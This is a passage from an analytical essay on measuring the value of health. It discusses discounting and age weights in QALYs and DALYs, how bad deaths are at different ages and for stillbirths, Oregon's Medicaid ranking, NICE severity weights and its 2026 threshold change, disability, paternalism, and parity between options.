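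For the newborn in programme C, L is 80 and r is 0.03. Since e^(−2.4) is about 0.09, her 80 years count as 0.91/0.03, or about 30. Her eightieth year counts for about 9% as much as her first. The total can never exceed 1/r, or 33.3 at this rate, so a life of a thousand years would count as only about three years more than hers.

One argument for discounting is that people prefer to have good things sooner, but a health authority doesn't have to copy people's impatience. Another is that the future is uncertain, but an analyst can allow for that directly by estimating the chance that the child survives to each age. The economists Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin made a less obvious argument based on costs, which nearly everyone agrees to discount. Suppose the authority discounts costs at 3% a year but doesn't discount health. If it put off a programme that costs £20,000 per QALY today for ten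 years, the cost would fall to about £15,000 per QALY, because the money would count for less and the health for just as much. Another delay would lower the cost per QALY further, so the authority would never have a reason to start.

Turner and colleagues note that some economists think this problem has little practical importance. A health authority has a budget to spend and patients to treat this year, so it usually can't postpone everything. Discounting health at 3% a year also makes one death today as bad as about 20 deaths a century from now, which is hard to accept. A toothache in 2060 will presumably hurt as much as one today. Some economists and philosophers therefore favour a lower discount rate for health than for costs.

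In 2003 the WHO recommended discounting both costs and health at 3%. Its 2021 guidance keeps 3% for costs but asks analysts to show results twice, with health discounted at 3% and with health not discounted. Turner and colleagues explain that the WHO wanted to show how much the rate matters without taking a side. That is fair to both sides, but an authority choosing between A and C would get C from one calculation and A from the other.

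The burden study stopped discounting with its 2010 edition. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the aim was to make DALYs easier to calculate and interpret. Choosing a rate of zero is still a judgment about how much the future matters. A zero rate gives deaths in childhood a larger share of the world's lost health than a rate of 3% does.

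### Weighting years by age

Until 2010 the standard DALY also gave more weight to some ages than to others. A year lived at age x counted as

0.16243 × x × e^(−0.04x)

This gives a weight of about 0.66 at age 5, a peak of 1.49 at 25 and 0.53 at 80. The constant 0.16243 kept the world's total burden about the same as it would have been without the weights.

Murray's reason was that children and old people depend on adults. When a mother of three falls ill, her children suffer too. The Slovenian paper instead describes productivity as the main rationale. The two reasons can lead to different conclusions. For example, four children may depend on a grandmother who looks after them, but economists wouldn't count her care as production.

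A defender can say that age weights don't discriminate in the way that weights for race or sex would, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. But a child who dies at six never reaches the years that count for more. The weights also mix up a person's health with her usefulness to others. If a mother's illness harms her children, researchers could count the harm to the children directly. *Burden of disease in Thailand*, which covers 1999 to 2004, kept the 3% discount rate but left out the age weights, on the grounds that children and older people shouldn't count for less than adults.

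The burden study dropped age weights and discounting together, for the same stated reason. *A scoping review of burden of disease studies estimating disability-adjusted life years* describes how the early researchers published results with and without both. They did so because these were social preferences with no single correct answer. The current results show only one set of choices.

### Which deaths are worst

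Without discounting or age weights, a newborn's death counts as the worst possible, because nobody else has as many years to lose, but many people don't believe it is the worst.

Ehlert (2024), in *Severity and death*, compares two accounts of why death is bad for the person who dies. (He leaves out the view, named after Epicurus, that it isn't bad for her at all, since health care exists partly to prolong lives.) On the life-comparative account, a death is as bad as the amount of well-being it takes away. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account also considers how strongly the victim is connected to the future she would have had:

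badness of death = well-being lost × strength of the connection

A 15-year-old has plans and memories and thinks of herself as someone with a future, while a newborn has no plans and no idea of herself, so she is only weakly connected to the woman she would become.

McMahan imagines a doctor who can save either a 35-year-old woman in childbirth or her baby. If saved, the woman would live another 35 years, while the baby has an incurable condition and would die at 35. Each would lose 35 years, so the two deaths are equally bad on the life-comparative account, but McMahan thinks the doctor should save the woman because her death would be worse for her, and not only because her family would miss her more. The accounts differ more sharply when the choice is between a newborn and a 15-year-old who could both live to 80. The newborn would lose 80 years and the teenager 65, so the newborn's death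 is worse on the life-comparative account. But if the newborn's connection to her future is only 0.3 and the teenager's is 1, the newborn's loss counts as 24 years against the teenager's 65, and the teenager's death is much worse.

Dean Jamison and colleagues built a similar idea into the DALY in *Incorporating Deaths Near the Time of Birth into Estimates* (2006). They multiplied the years lost by a factor that rises gradually from zero at 13 weeks before birth. In the version they used for their results, it reaches 0.3 at birth and 1 at age five. One of their reasons was that the standard formula couldn't make a death at 20 much worse than a death at birth. Even with full age weights and an implausibly high discount rate of 10%, the death at 20 was only 1.7 times as bad. In 1985 a committee of the American Institute of Medicine had judged it about twice as bad, and preliminary studies by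 one of Jamison's team suggested three or four times.

Jamison and colleagues admit that nobody has a defensible estimate of this ratio. The ratio matters for adults as well as babies. In low- and middle-income countries, their version raised cardiovascular disease's share of the total burden from 12.9% to 14.2%, because it gave early deaths less weight.

Weighting deaths in this way can produce odd results. Suppose a baby with a heart defect would die at birth without surgery, which counts as a loss of 24 years. Surgeons save her, but the defect kills her at 15, which counts as a loss of 65 years. The operation has given her 15 years of life but added 41 years to the recorded burden of disease. An analyst can avoid this by counting the years she gains instead of the years she loses, but must then decide how much those 15 years are worth to someone who, on McMahan's account, had little interest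 in them at birth. His account also seems to imply that death is less bad for an adult with severe dementia, which some people will accept and others will find outrageous.

Counting the newborn's future at 0.3 would reduce C from 80 QALYs to 24 and put it last, even without discounting.

### Deaths just before birth

The burden study distinguishes much more sharply between deaths before and after birth. Dandona and Solberg (2023), in *Recognising stillbirth as a loss of life*, point out that a baby born at 24 weeks who dies straight away counts for about 86 DALYs, while a baby who dies in the womb at 40 weeks counts for none. There were nearly 2 million stillbirths in 2021, compared with 2.4 million newborn deaths in 2019.

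*Valuing Stillbirths* (Phillips and Millum, 2015) shows how this can affect spending. In the late 1990s, a programme in Mwanza, Tanzania, tested pregnant women for syphilis and treated those who had it with penicillin. Untreated syphilis causes many stillbirths and makes babies more likely to be born underweight. If only the effect on birth weight counted, the programme cost $92.56 per DALY. If each stillbirth counted like the death of an infant, it cost $8.88, which made it competitive with childhood vaccines. If stillbirths don't count, a country could also lower its recorded burden by cutting care in pregnancy so that babies died before birth instead of just after it, even though this would not improve health.

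Phillips and Millum consider four objections to counting stillbirths:

- *A fetus isn't yet a member of the population.* They reply that this would be a good reason if DALYs only described a population, but governments also use them to set priorities.
- *Counting stillbirths means counting miscarriages too.* It doesn't, if the loss starts to count only at a certain stage of pregnancy and then grows.
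- *Counting fetal deaths threatens the right to abortion.* They argue that a death can harm a fetus even if causing it is permissible, and they would leave voluntary abortions out of the measure.
- *Birth matters morally.* The philosopher Mary Anne Warren argued that birth changes a baby's relations with other people. Phillips and Millum answer that this could justify giving newborns more weight, but it can't justify giving a fetus none the day before.

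They propose that the loss should rise from zero at 28 weeks, when a fetus may be able to feel pain, to the full value of a newborn's death at birth, with most of the increase near the end. The exact curve is arbitrary, but it is easier to defend than a jump from 0 to 86 during labour. Their reply about abortion is weaker as an account of health, because they admit the fetus may be harmed in the same way in both cases. They leave abortion out because policymakers disagree about whether to prevent it, so the measure depends partly on what people want to use it for.

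The burden study counts stillbirths separately. In 2010, *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (6 of 7)* described the count as a parallel statistic outside the DALY total and warned that decision-makers might take such a statistic less seriously. The study's more recent estimates appear in a separate paper by Comfort, McHugh and colleagues (2024), *Global, regional, and national stillbirths at 20 weeks' gestation or longer*.

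### Adding up across people

Besides deciding how much one person gains or loses, the authority has to combine the gains of different people. The usual method is to add them up and choose the option with the largest total. Turner and colleagues quote the slogan "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", which means that a healthy year counts the same whether it goes to a banker or a prisoner, and whether it comes from a measles vaccine or a safer road.

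The main argument for maximising total health is that doing otherwise leaves people less healthy than they could have been. If a budget could bring 80 QALYs and the authority chooses a programme that brings 48, people lose 32 QALYs, and the authority owes them a reason. The rule also makes it harder for a well-organised patient group to get more than its share. Someone who didn't know which patient she would be would expect the most health under this rule.

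But people care about more than the average outcome. Adding up years treats one extra year for certain as equal to an even chance of two years or none. In studies of such gambles, people consistently do not value these options equally. If most of them prefer the certain year, someone who didn't know which patient she would be might also prefer a rule that protected her from the worst outcomes, even if it produced less health overall.

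Oregon tried ranking treatments by cost and benefit around 1990. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by paying for fewer treatments. A commission ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, so that the legislature could start from the top and pay for as many as the budget allowed. David Hadorn, a doctor who analysed the first draft in 1991, pointed out that it ranked capping a tooth slightly above removing an inflamed appendix. Capping a tooth cost $38 and improved a patient's quality of life by 0.08 for four years, a gain of 0.32 QALYs. Removing an appendix cost $5,744 and improved it by 0.97 for 48 years, a gain of about 47 QALYs. Both therefore cost roughly $120 per QALY.

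Many people were appalled that capping a tooth could rank above saving a life. Defenders of the method replied that the critics were comparing one tooth with one life, when the price of one appendix operation would pay for 150 caps. That corrects the comparison, but many people would still choose saving the life over 150 caps. Hadorn thought the list conflicted with the "rule of rescue", the sense that we must save an identifiable person from death if we can. Others blamed the commission's crude estimates of costs and benefits. Better estimates would have moved individual treatments up or down the list, but the method would still have counted some number of caps as worth more than a life.

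The commission withdrew the draft and sorted treatments into broad categories, with those that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top. Its members then used their judgements about particular cases to correct the formula, moving by hand any treatment whose position seemed wrong.

### Priority for the worst off

Suppose one treatment raises a patient's quality weight from 0.2 to 0.4 for a year, and another raises a different patient's from 0.7 to 0.9. Each treatment adds 0.2 QALYs, but many people would help the sicker patient first. A health service can prioritize the sicker patient by multiplying her gains by a number greater than 1.

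NICE does this by estimating how many future QALYs a patient with the condition will lose under current care, compared with someone in the general population of the same age and sex. The loss can qualify in either of two ways. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost, and the proportional shortfall is the share of expected QALYs lost. NICE uses whichever gives the higher weight:

| Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight on QALYs gained |
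|---|---|---|
| Under 12 QALYs | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

A man of 40 who could expect 33 more QALYs but will have only 13 because of his disease loses 20, so each QALY he gains from treatment counts as 1.7. A woman of 80 who could expect six QALYs but will have only 0.6 loses just 5.4, but that is 90% of what she had left, so each QALY she gains counts as 1.2. With a weight of 1.7, a drug that costs £34,000 per QALY is judged as cost-effective as an unweighted one that costs £20,000.

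The cut-offs raise the same difficulty as thresholds for disease. A patient who loses 17.9 QALYs gets a weight of 1.2, and one who loses 18 gets 1.7. NICE introduced the weights in 2022 to replace a bonus for treatments at the end of life, and set them so that the overall effect on spending would be about the same. The weights are therefore a poor guide to how much more people think the sickest patients should count. NICE reports that proportional shortfall determines the weight in most decisions. Its new value set would have lowered the weight in only two of the 57 decisions it re-examined.

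Ehlert thinks proportional shortfall is a mistake. On that measure, if both could have expected to live to 80, a 40-year-old who will die at 50 is as badly off as a 70-year-old who will die at 72 and a half, since each loses three-quarters of the remaining years. He argues that if these were two possible deaths for the same person, the earlier one must be worse. Norway uses absolute shortfall, which fits his view, and the Netherlands uses proportional shortfall, partly to avoid favouring the young. His argument is convincing about which death is the greater loss but less so about whom to help, because someone might think that a patient about to lose everything she has left has an urgent claim even if she has little left. Neither measure includes past ill health, so a woman of 70 who has been ill since childhood gets no extra weight for it.

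The shortfall measures don't fit McMahan's account either. Both rate a dying newborn as a more severe case than a dying 15-year-old, and Ehlert knows of no severity measure that does the opposite.

### Saving disabled people's lives

A life-saving treatment earns fewer QALYs when the patient is disabled. If a paralysed woman's quality weight is 0.6, saving her life for ten years brings 6 QALYs, while saving someone in full health for ten years brings 10. Her life may matter as much to her as anyone else's does to them, and giving her lower priority for treatment seems to add an injustice to her disability.

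One reply is that agencies such as NICE assess treatments and don't choose between patients in an emergency room. If NICE approves an antibiotic, disabled patients get it too. This answers part of the objection, but a drug for a disabling disease goes only to people with that disease, so giving their lives a low weight can make the drug look like poor value.

Another reply is that, as with blindness, a low weight also makes a cure look more worth funding. Setting the weight at 1 would stop disabled people from being at a disadvantage when lives are to be saved, but the calculation would then show no gain from a cure. Disability advocates can accept this and still object to using the same number for both purposes. They may want help with walking and also want an ambulance service to value their lives as much as anyone else's.

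The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private American body that assesses the value of drugs, offers an alternative called the equal value of life years gained. This measure gives every added year of life the same weight, about 0.85, whatever the patient's condition. Ten extra years therefore count as 8.5 for the paralysed woman and for everyone else. Improvements in quality of life during years patients would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs.

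This avoids ranking lives by disability, but it also leaves out differences that patients care about. If two cancer drugs both add two years, and patients on one of them spend those years vomiting, the drugs get the same score for the added time. The institute publishes the equal-value figure alongside the QALY figure, so readers can see when the two differ. A health service that wants to rank treatments still has to choose one figure or find a way to combine them.

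The objection has had more influence on law in the United States than in Britain. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan, partly because the state had used a survey in which the public rated the quality of life with various disabilities. Oregon removed those ratings and got approval in 1993. Since 2010 a federal statute has barred Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, from using cost per QALY, or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for deciding what to cover. A federal rule issued in 2024 also forbids organisations that receive federal health funding to deny or limit care by using measures that place a lower value on extending a disabled person's life. These laws don't forbid researchers to calculate QALYs, and the 2024 rule leaves room for measures that value everyone's added years equally.

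### The three programmes under different rules

The authority can now calculate its totals under several rules. We assume that the cancer patients in B and the newborn in C would otherwise die almost at once, so both qualify for a severity weight of 1.7, while A's patients get no extra weight. The new value set again stands for the median changes in NICE's decisions.

| Rule | A: skin disease | B: cancer | C: newborn | Most QALYs |
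|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, 1993 value set | 70 | 48 | 80 | C |
| 3% discounting, 1993 value set | 69 | 47 | 30 | A |
| 3% discounting, new value set | 43 | 53 | 30 | B |
| 3% discounting, 1993 value set, severity weights | 69 | 79 | 52 | B |

The medical facts are the same in every row. A's lead in the second row depends on adding up many small benefits. Each patient gains about 0.2 QALYs, and the gains of about 150 patients equal the newborn's discounted life. Someone who thinks that no amount of mild itching can outweigh a child's death will reject that result, just as many people in Oregon rejected the result about teeth.

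Even a very low discount rate can erase C's lead. A overtakes C at about 0.35% a year on the 1993 value set, and B overtakes C at about 1% on the new one. Turner and colleagues report that national guidelines generally recommend between 1.5% and 5% for health, so a country that followed its guideline and used no severity weights would rank C below A on the 1993 value set and below B on the new one.

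## Setting health against other goods

Even if everyone accepts the authority's totals and agrees that programme C produces the most health, the authority might still do better to spend the money on schools or leave it with taxpayers. People make similar choices in their own lives all the time. As Massin (2026) observes in *Health is not our most precious asset*, people call health their most precious possession but still drink wine, ski and sunbathe. Others take dangerous jobs because the pay is better. Some of them underestimate the risk, but a drinker who knew exactly how much a glass of wine would shorten her life could still sensibly drink it.

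### Why health is good for a person

How much health is worth giving up depends partly on why it is good to have. In *Why is Health Good for You?* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Ian Dunkle imagines a boy who asks why he should brush his teeth. His mother says that brushing is good for him because it will keep his teeth healthy, and he shrugs. Repeating that healthy teeth are good for him would be circular. Dunkle thinks philosophers have neglected the boy's question because they wanted to settle what health is first. He examines what answer follows from each of three kinds of definition of health.

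If health is normal functioning, as Boorse holds, then it is mostly good as a means. A sound leg gets you around, and a steady heart keeps you from fainting. But many prostate cancers never cause a symptom, and infertility may not matter to someone who doesn't want children. Defenders of this view say that normal functioning still gives people opportunities, which are worth having even if they go unused. Dunkle responds by comparing two buckets of Halloween sweets. One holds more than you could eat, mostly kinds you like but wouldn't pick. The other holds fewer, but still plenty, including many of your favourites. The second may well be better, so more opportunities don't always make a life better.

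Wakefield counts a condition as a disorder only if it is harmful, so avoiding disorders is good for you by definition. Dunkle objects that this asserts the value of health without explaining it. The boy would learn only that he should care about his teeth because their health is good for him.

A third kind of definition links health to agency, for example by defining it as the ability to pursue the goals a person actually has. People value being able to act for what it brings them and perhaps also for its own sake, in which case health is part of a good life as well as a means to one. Dunkle likes this approach best but thinks nobody has yet got it right. Such a definition seems to make health easier for the lazy to attain than for the ambitious. And if a brain injury left a woman as contented as a baby, her goals might match her abilities perfectly even though she could no longer choose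 worthwhile ones.

Someone could also hold that health is good in itself, apart from anything it does for us. A person with a tiny tumour that will never grow, hurt or worry anyone might still pay to be rid of it. If they expect no benefit from this, they value health for its own sake. Massin wouldn't pay, because he regards health as a means to whatever gives life meaning.

These answers call for different measurements. If health is good in itself, the authority should count every departure from normal functioning, including the harmless tumour. If it is good as a means, the authority should find out what people can do. If only well-being matters in the end, it should ask people how their lives are going. By that measure, dialysis patients, whose moods hardly differed from those of healthy people, would seem to have lost very little, and a programme against loneliness might do more good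 than one against kidney disease.

### Measuring health and measuring its value

Quality weights combine measuring how much health a person has with judging how bad their condition is to have, and Daniel Hausman wants to keep these two tasks apart. Hearing and walking share no unit, so it isn't clear what it would mean to say that a deaf man has more or less health than a man with a bad knee. We can still ask whose condition is worse to have. Health economists ask people that question and then treat the answers as amounts of health.

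Hausman accepts putting values on states of health, but he thinks economists measure the wrong value. In an article called *Valuing health*, he distinguishes the private value of a health state from its public value. The private value depends on the activities and goals a person has already chosen, so a stiff finger is worse for a pianist than for a lawyer. The public value takes account of the whole range of important activities, so it is the same for both. In his book *Valuing Health* (2015), he argues that the public value depends on how much a state limits people's activities and how much suffering it brings. On this view, an authority should try to keep many kinds of life open to people without asking what each patient plans to do.

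Hausman values a wide range of choices, which is a sensible aim for an authority choosing for millions of people with different preferences, even if no single person needs the variety. Dunkle's sweets example is therefore less of a problem for him than the need for somebody to list the important activities. If having children is on the list, the authority would count infertility as a serious harm even in a person who never wanted children.

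The philosopher John Broome thinks that anyone who studies the burden of disease should measure its effects on well-being instead. Hausman replies that nobody can measure well-being in the way science and policy need. In *Is Well-being Measurable after All?*, Alexandrova argues that he reaches this conclusion only because he demands too much of the concept and is too pessimistic about existing questionnaires. If she is right, Hausman loses a practical reason for considering only activities and suffering. He could still argue on political grounds that governments should enable people to live as they choose and leave them to find their own happiness.

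### What a QALY may cost

The authority needs to know when an improvement in health costs too much, whichever value it measures. Many health services compare a treatment's cost per QALY with a threshold, which can represent either of two things.

A cost-effectiveness threshold can represent the health that patients elsewhere lose. When England's National Health Service (NHS) buys a new drug from a fixed budget, it has less to spend on nurses, scans and older drugs. Suppose those services produce one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for every £15,000, a figure the British health department uses in its own assessments. Spending £1 million on a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY then gains about 33 QALYs and loses about 67. In this sense, the right threshold is a fact about the health service, though it is hard to estimate.

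A threshold can also represent what society is willing to pay, meaning how much of other goods people would give up for one more QALY. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to avoid an illness, but the answers still reflect what people value. If people would pay £30,000 for a QALY that the NHS can produce for £15,000, they have a good reason to give the NHS a larger budget. That doesn't mean the NHS should pay £30,000 per QALY for drugs from its existing budget.

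The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) explains that NICE had no explicit threshold when it began work in 1999. In 2004, NICE adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. This range reflected what its committees had already been accepting and seemed a workable compromise between affordability and access.

### The 2026 increase

That range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 on 31 March 2026. The increase was part of a medicines deal that the British and American governments had announced the previous December. According to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026), British pharmaceutical exports to the United States, worth at least £5 billion a year, will be tariff-free for at least three years. Britain also capped the rebate that companies pay on branded medicines at 15% until the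 end of 2028, and promised to raise spending on innovative medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of national income over ten years. NICE's new value set was part of the same announcement but followed a separate timetable.

NICE already approved 91% of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expected the higher threshold to add three to five approvals a year (NICE, 2025). The first two additions were for a brain cancer and a rare stomach cancer. For drugs already under evaluation, NICE planned to apply the £5,000 increase automatically, without another committee discussion. A drug could therefore go from rejection to approval without new evidence of its effect on patients. If programme C cost £2 million, its 80 QALYs would cost £25,000 each, in the middle of the old range and at the bottom of the new one.

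Previously only NICE's board could change the threshold, and it had a legal duty to consider health and social care. In *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025), the department proposed letting ministers set the figure, and the new regulations took effect on 24 March 2026. Ministers can direct NICE on the threshold for new medicines and other technologies, but not on its other methods or its decision about a particular drug. NICE also no longer has to consult the public on changes that follow from such a direction.

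The department's response to the consultation (2026) reports 203 replies, 76% of which opposed dropping the duty to consult. It also reports that 57% disagreed with limiting the new power to the threshold, but this result is harder to interpret because they had different reasons. Many objected to ministers having the power at all, while some businesses wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods.

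The department went ahead on the grounds that the threshold is a matter of public policy, because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, made a similar point in its statement on the change, saying that the government should decide health spending in a tax-funded service. This is a good argument if the threshold represents what society is willing to pay, since voters can remove ministers but not NICE's board. But if the threshold represents health lost elsewhere, the argument is poor, because ministers can decide how much to spend on hospitals but not how many QALYs that spending will produce.

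The strongest criticism of the deal uses that second sense. Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026), in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, estimate that the English NHS will need an extra £44.7 billion by 2036. They calculate that, without new funding, cuts to other care would cause about 229,000 excess deaths. They think the money would do more good elsewhere, for example in programmes against smoking, which cost at most £6,875 per QALY. Since NICE approves most of the drugs it assesses, they also doubt that the deal will bring in many new ones, and expect the NHS mainly to pay more for medicines it would have bought anyway.

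*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026) replies that this calculation leaves out the health gained from the extra medicines. NICE's approval rate also leaves out drugs that companies never submit or submit late. According to industry figures, 59% of the medicines launched worldwide between 2012 and 2021 were available in Britain, compared with 85% in the United States. The paper adds that prices often fall by more than 90% once a drug loses patent protection, and that governments may legitimately weigh health against trade and growth. AstraZeneca had paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge over medicine prices. After the deal, it announced £300 million of investment in Britain.

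To test the method, the reply applies it to recent pay rises for resident doctors (hospital doctors in training) and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. That makes the original figure of 229,000 less startling but not wrong, because pay rises from a fixed budget can displace care too. Leaving out the benefits is a more serious fault, and it makes the original figure look too high. Even so, if the NHS could produce a QALY for £15,000 elsewhere, a drug at £25,000 per QALY brings 60% of the health the same money would have bought, and one at £35,000 brings 43%. A net loss of health therefore seems likely unless the budget grows, the £15,000 estimate is far too low, or later price cuts make up the difference.

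The government could accept that loss and still defend the deal for the sake of exports and jobs. Cross and colleagues reply that those gains shrank when a US Supreme Court ruling reduced the threatened tariff from 100% to 10%. Better forecasts could settle how large the gains are, but they could not settle how many jobs are worth a year of healthy life.

### Health against liberty

Money allows us to compare a drug with a school, but laws that protect people from themselves are harder to value in money. In 2008, Bette Liu and colleagues pooled studies of motorcycle crashes and estimated that a helmet lowers a rider's risk of death by 42%. In an imaginary country without a helmet law, 100,000 people ride bareheaded. A law would save ten of them a year, each with 40 healthy years ahead, so it would gain 400 QALYs annually. The health minister and the justice minister both accept these figures.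 The health minister supports the law, but the justice minister says that adults should be allowed to risk their own lives.

The health minister tries to include the riders' loss in the sum. She asks them how much healthy life they would give up for a year of riding bareheaded, and the average answer is half a day. Over 100,000 riders this comes to about 137 years, much less than 400, so the law seems to do more good than harm. She adds that each year of riding bareheaded shortens a rider's expected life by about a day and a half. The riders therefore seem to be making a mistake by their own standards.

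The justice minister proposes telling riders about the risk instead of requiring helmets. Suppose the government does this, and half the riders buy helmets. The other half now know the risk and think the wind in their hair is worth it. Forcing them to wear helmets would make them healthier but, in their own judgement, worse off. The health minister can reply that their families have a stake in their survival and that taxpayers will pay for their brain injuries. The justice minister can reply that the same reasoning would justify banning mountaineering. The ministers agree about all the law's effects on health but disagree about who is entitled to decide. The justice minister would object even if the riders hardly minded wearing helmets.

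Britain made helmets compulsory for motorcyclists in 1973 and exempted Sikhs who wear turbans in 1976. A member of parliament could support both laws while accepting that a turban protects the skull less well than a helmet. She might think that religious freedom justifies a risk to health that the pleasure of riding bareheaded does not. That view ranks one liberty above another, a judgment she could not derive from accident statistics.

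### When neither option is better

Health and other goods may be what philosophers call incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Incommensurable goods can sometimes still be compared. No unit measures both pain and music, yet a lifetime of agony is clearly worse than giving up a choir. Comparisons are more difficult when the two losses are closer in severity.

A violinist has a painful wrist. An operation would end the pain, but she would never play professionally again. She thinks about it for months and concludes that neither choice is better. It might seem to follow that they are equally good, but the small-improvement argument aims to show that they aren't:

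1. The operation is not better than keeping the violin, and keeping the violin is not better than the operation.
2. The surgeon now offers an improved operation with a recovery that is one week shorter. It is better than the original operation.
3. If the original operation and keeping the violin were equally good, the improved operation would have to be better than keeping the violin, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.
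4. But the improved operation is not better than keeping the violin. A week hardly matters next to a career.
5. So the original operation and keeping the violin are not equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that choices like these can be compared, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Her reasoning can be illustrated with a much worse musical life, in which the violinist can play for only five minutes a month, in agony. The operation is clearly better than that, so the two can be compared. If the musical life then improves a little at a time until it matches the one she has, it would be strange for one more minute of playing to make the comparison impossible. Critics answer that this argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems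 to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

Another reply is that the violinist doesn't know which choice is better. Suppose you have two large jars of coins and can't tell which holds more money. Adding a penny to one won't help you decide, but either one jar holds more or they hold the same amount. Similarly, the operation might be slightly better or slightly worse than keeping the violin, even if she can't tell which. Her verdicts in steps 1 and 4 would then reflect her ignorance, and the argument would fail.

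Chang's defenders can point out that you could count the coins. The violinist may already know everything relevant about both lives, including how each would feel, and it is hard to say what further fact would show that one is slightly better. This makes ignorance a less natural explanation in her case but doesn't rule it out, since some truths about value may be impossible for anyone to know. Broome offers a third explanation, that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so in some cases it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that one option is better.

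We could apply the same test to the time trade-off. Suppose someone can't choose between ten years in poor health and seven healthy ones. If the two lives are equally good, adding a week to the healthy life should make her prefer it. But suppose she still can't choose, even as the healthy life is extended to nine years. Her answers then fit every quality weight from 0.7 to 0.9.

If the patients in programmes A and B were in that state, A would gain 105 QALYs and B 42 at the lower weight, while A would gain 35 and B 54 at the higher one. Programme C gains 80 at either weight, so A would rank first at the lower weight and last at the higher one. Better interviews might narrow the range if the respondent is merely unsure, but not if the two lives are on a par, because then there is no more exact number to find.

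## What kind of difficulty this is

If two lives are on a par, no interview will produce a more exact quality weight. Parity may explain one kind of trouble in specifying health, but it doesn't explain why Finnish doctors split over menopause, or why the same blood pressure reading counts as hypertension in Chicago but not in Paris. Philosophers have offered several other explanations for disputes like these. Each implies something different about what would end the dispute, so we can test them on the cases so far.

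### Missing facts

People may disagree because they don't know enough. Hofmann (2021), in *Vagueness in Medicine*, describes three kinds of ignorance that research can reduce. Doctors may know how often a treatment works but not whether it will work for this patient. They may know what could happen but not how likely it is. Or they may be unaware of an effect, as they once were of thalidomide's side effects. Hofmann distinguishes these from indeterminacy, which is difficulty in classifying what we have found.

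Ignorance explains only part of the disagreement about health. Evidence does sometimes narrow disputes. Evelyn Hooker's tests refuted the claim that homosexuality always comes with mental disturbance, and a test that could identify the harmless thyroid tumours would spare many people an operation. But people who know more don't always agree more. Finnish doctors disagreed among themselves about as much as laypeople did, and the American and European committees chose different thresholds for hypertension even though they had largely the same trials to go on.

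Some cases combine a missing fact with a question that no fact would answer. In ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells grow in a milk duct of the breast but have not spread into the tissue around it. Doctors can't reliably tell which growths will spread. Even if a test could predict this, they would still have to decide whether to use the word "cancer" for growths that will never spread. Hofmann mentions a proposal to call such growths "indolent lesions of epithelial origin", which avoids the frightening word "cancer".

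### Vagueness and open texture

Words such as "heap" and "pink" have borderline cases because heaps shrink and colours fade gradually. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann distinguished this vagueness from what he called open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his examples. If the cat next door grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, past use of the word "cat" would not settle whether it was still a cat. The same is true of the word "gold" if a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Waismann wrote that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot", because nobody knows in advance where the next gap will appear.

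Vagueness explains why someone has to choose a cut-off, but not why people disagree about where to put it. Many disputes do arise around the middle of gradual scales, but an exact rule doesn't by itself end them. Blood pressure thresholds of 140/90 and 130/80 are both exact, as are waist-to-height cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6, and people still disagree about which to adopt.

Open texture fits best where technology has produced new kinds of cases. Before scans, doctors mostly found a cancer because it had grown large or made someone ill, so they rarely had to ask whether "cancer" covers a tumour that would never do either. Shapiro and Roberts take a similar example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. "Mother" used to be clear enough, but now one woman can provide the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up. Speakers can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take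 on several senses, or coin new terms, as the obesity commission did with "preclinical obesity".

But grief and attraction to one's own sex are not new, so disputes about them can't come from a failure to foresee them. Open texture is also too common to explain what is special about health. If Waismann is right, "gold" has it too. Scientists once identified gold by its spectrum and now use its atomic number, and hardly anyone outside chemistry had a reason to object.

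### Concepts that describe and evaluate

Bernard Williams discussed "thick" concepts, such as courage and treachery, which both describe and evaluate, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The facts limit which acts we can call treacherous, and calling an act treacherous normally gives a reason against it. Williams rejected the view that these two parts are separable, so that a description settles which acts are treacherous and the speaker's disapproval is added to it. He doubted that someone who didn't understand the point of the disapproval could work out which new acts to call treacherous. An outsider needn't share the disapproval but must be able to see why others feel it.

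Hofmann thinks that many medical concepts are thick and that, if Williams is right, descriptive content alone can't settle which conditions are diseases. On that view, a purely descriptive rule should work for the patients it was designed for but less well for new ones. This seems to have happened with bone density. Comparing a patient with young adults works for a woman of 70, but doctors assessing children relied partly on what they already believed about disease. The experiment about Katie's intuitive decisions also fits this view, since people's ratings of whether her mind was working properly depended on how well her life was going.

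But thick concepts don't always lead to disagreement. People who all hate treachery can agree quite easily about who is a traitor. On Williams's account, we should expect disputes where people value different things, as with deafness, which some signing communities don't regard as a loss. But the account doesn't settle which evaluations belong in the concept of health. The people who rated a man as less healthy because he was evil were also mixing evaluation with description, and almost nobody thinks they were right to do so.

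### Disputes that belong to the concept

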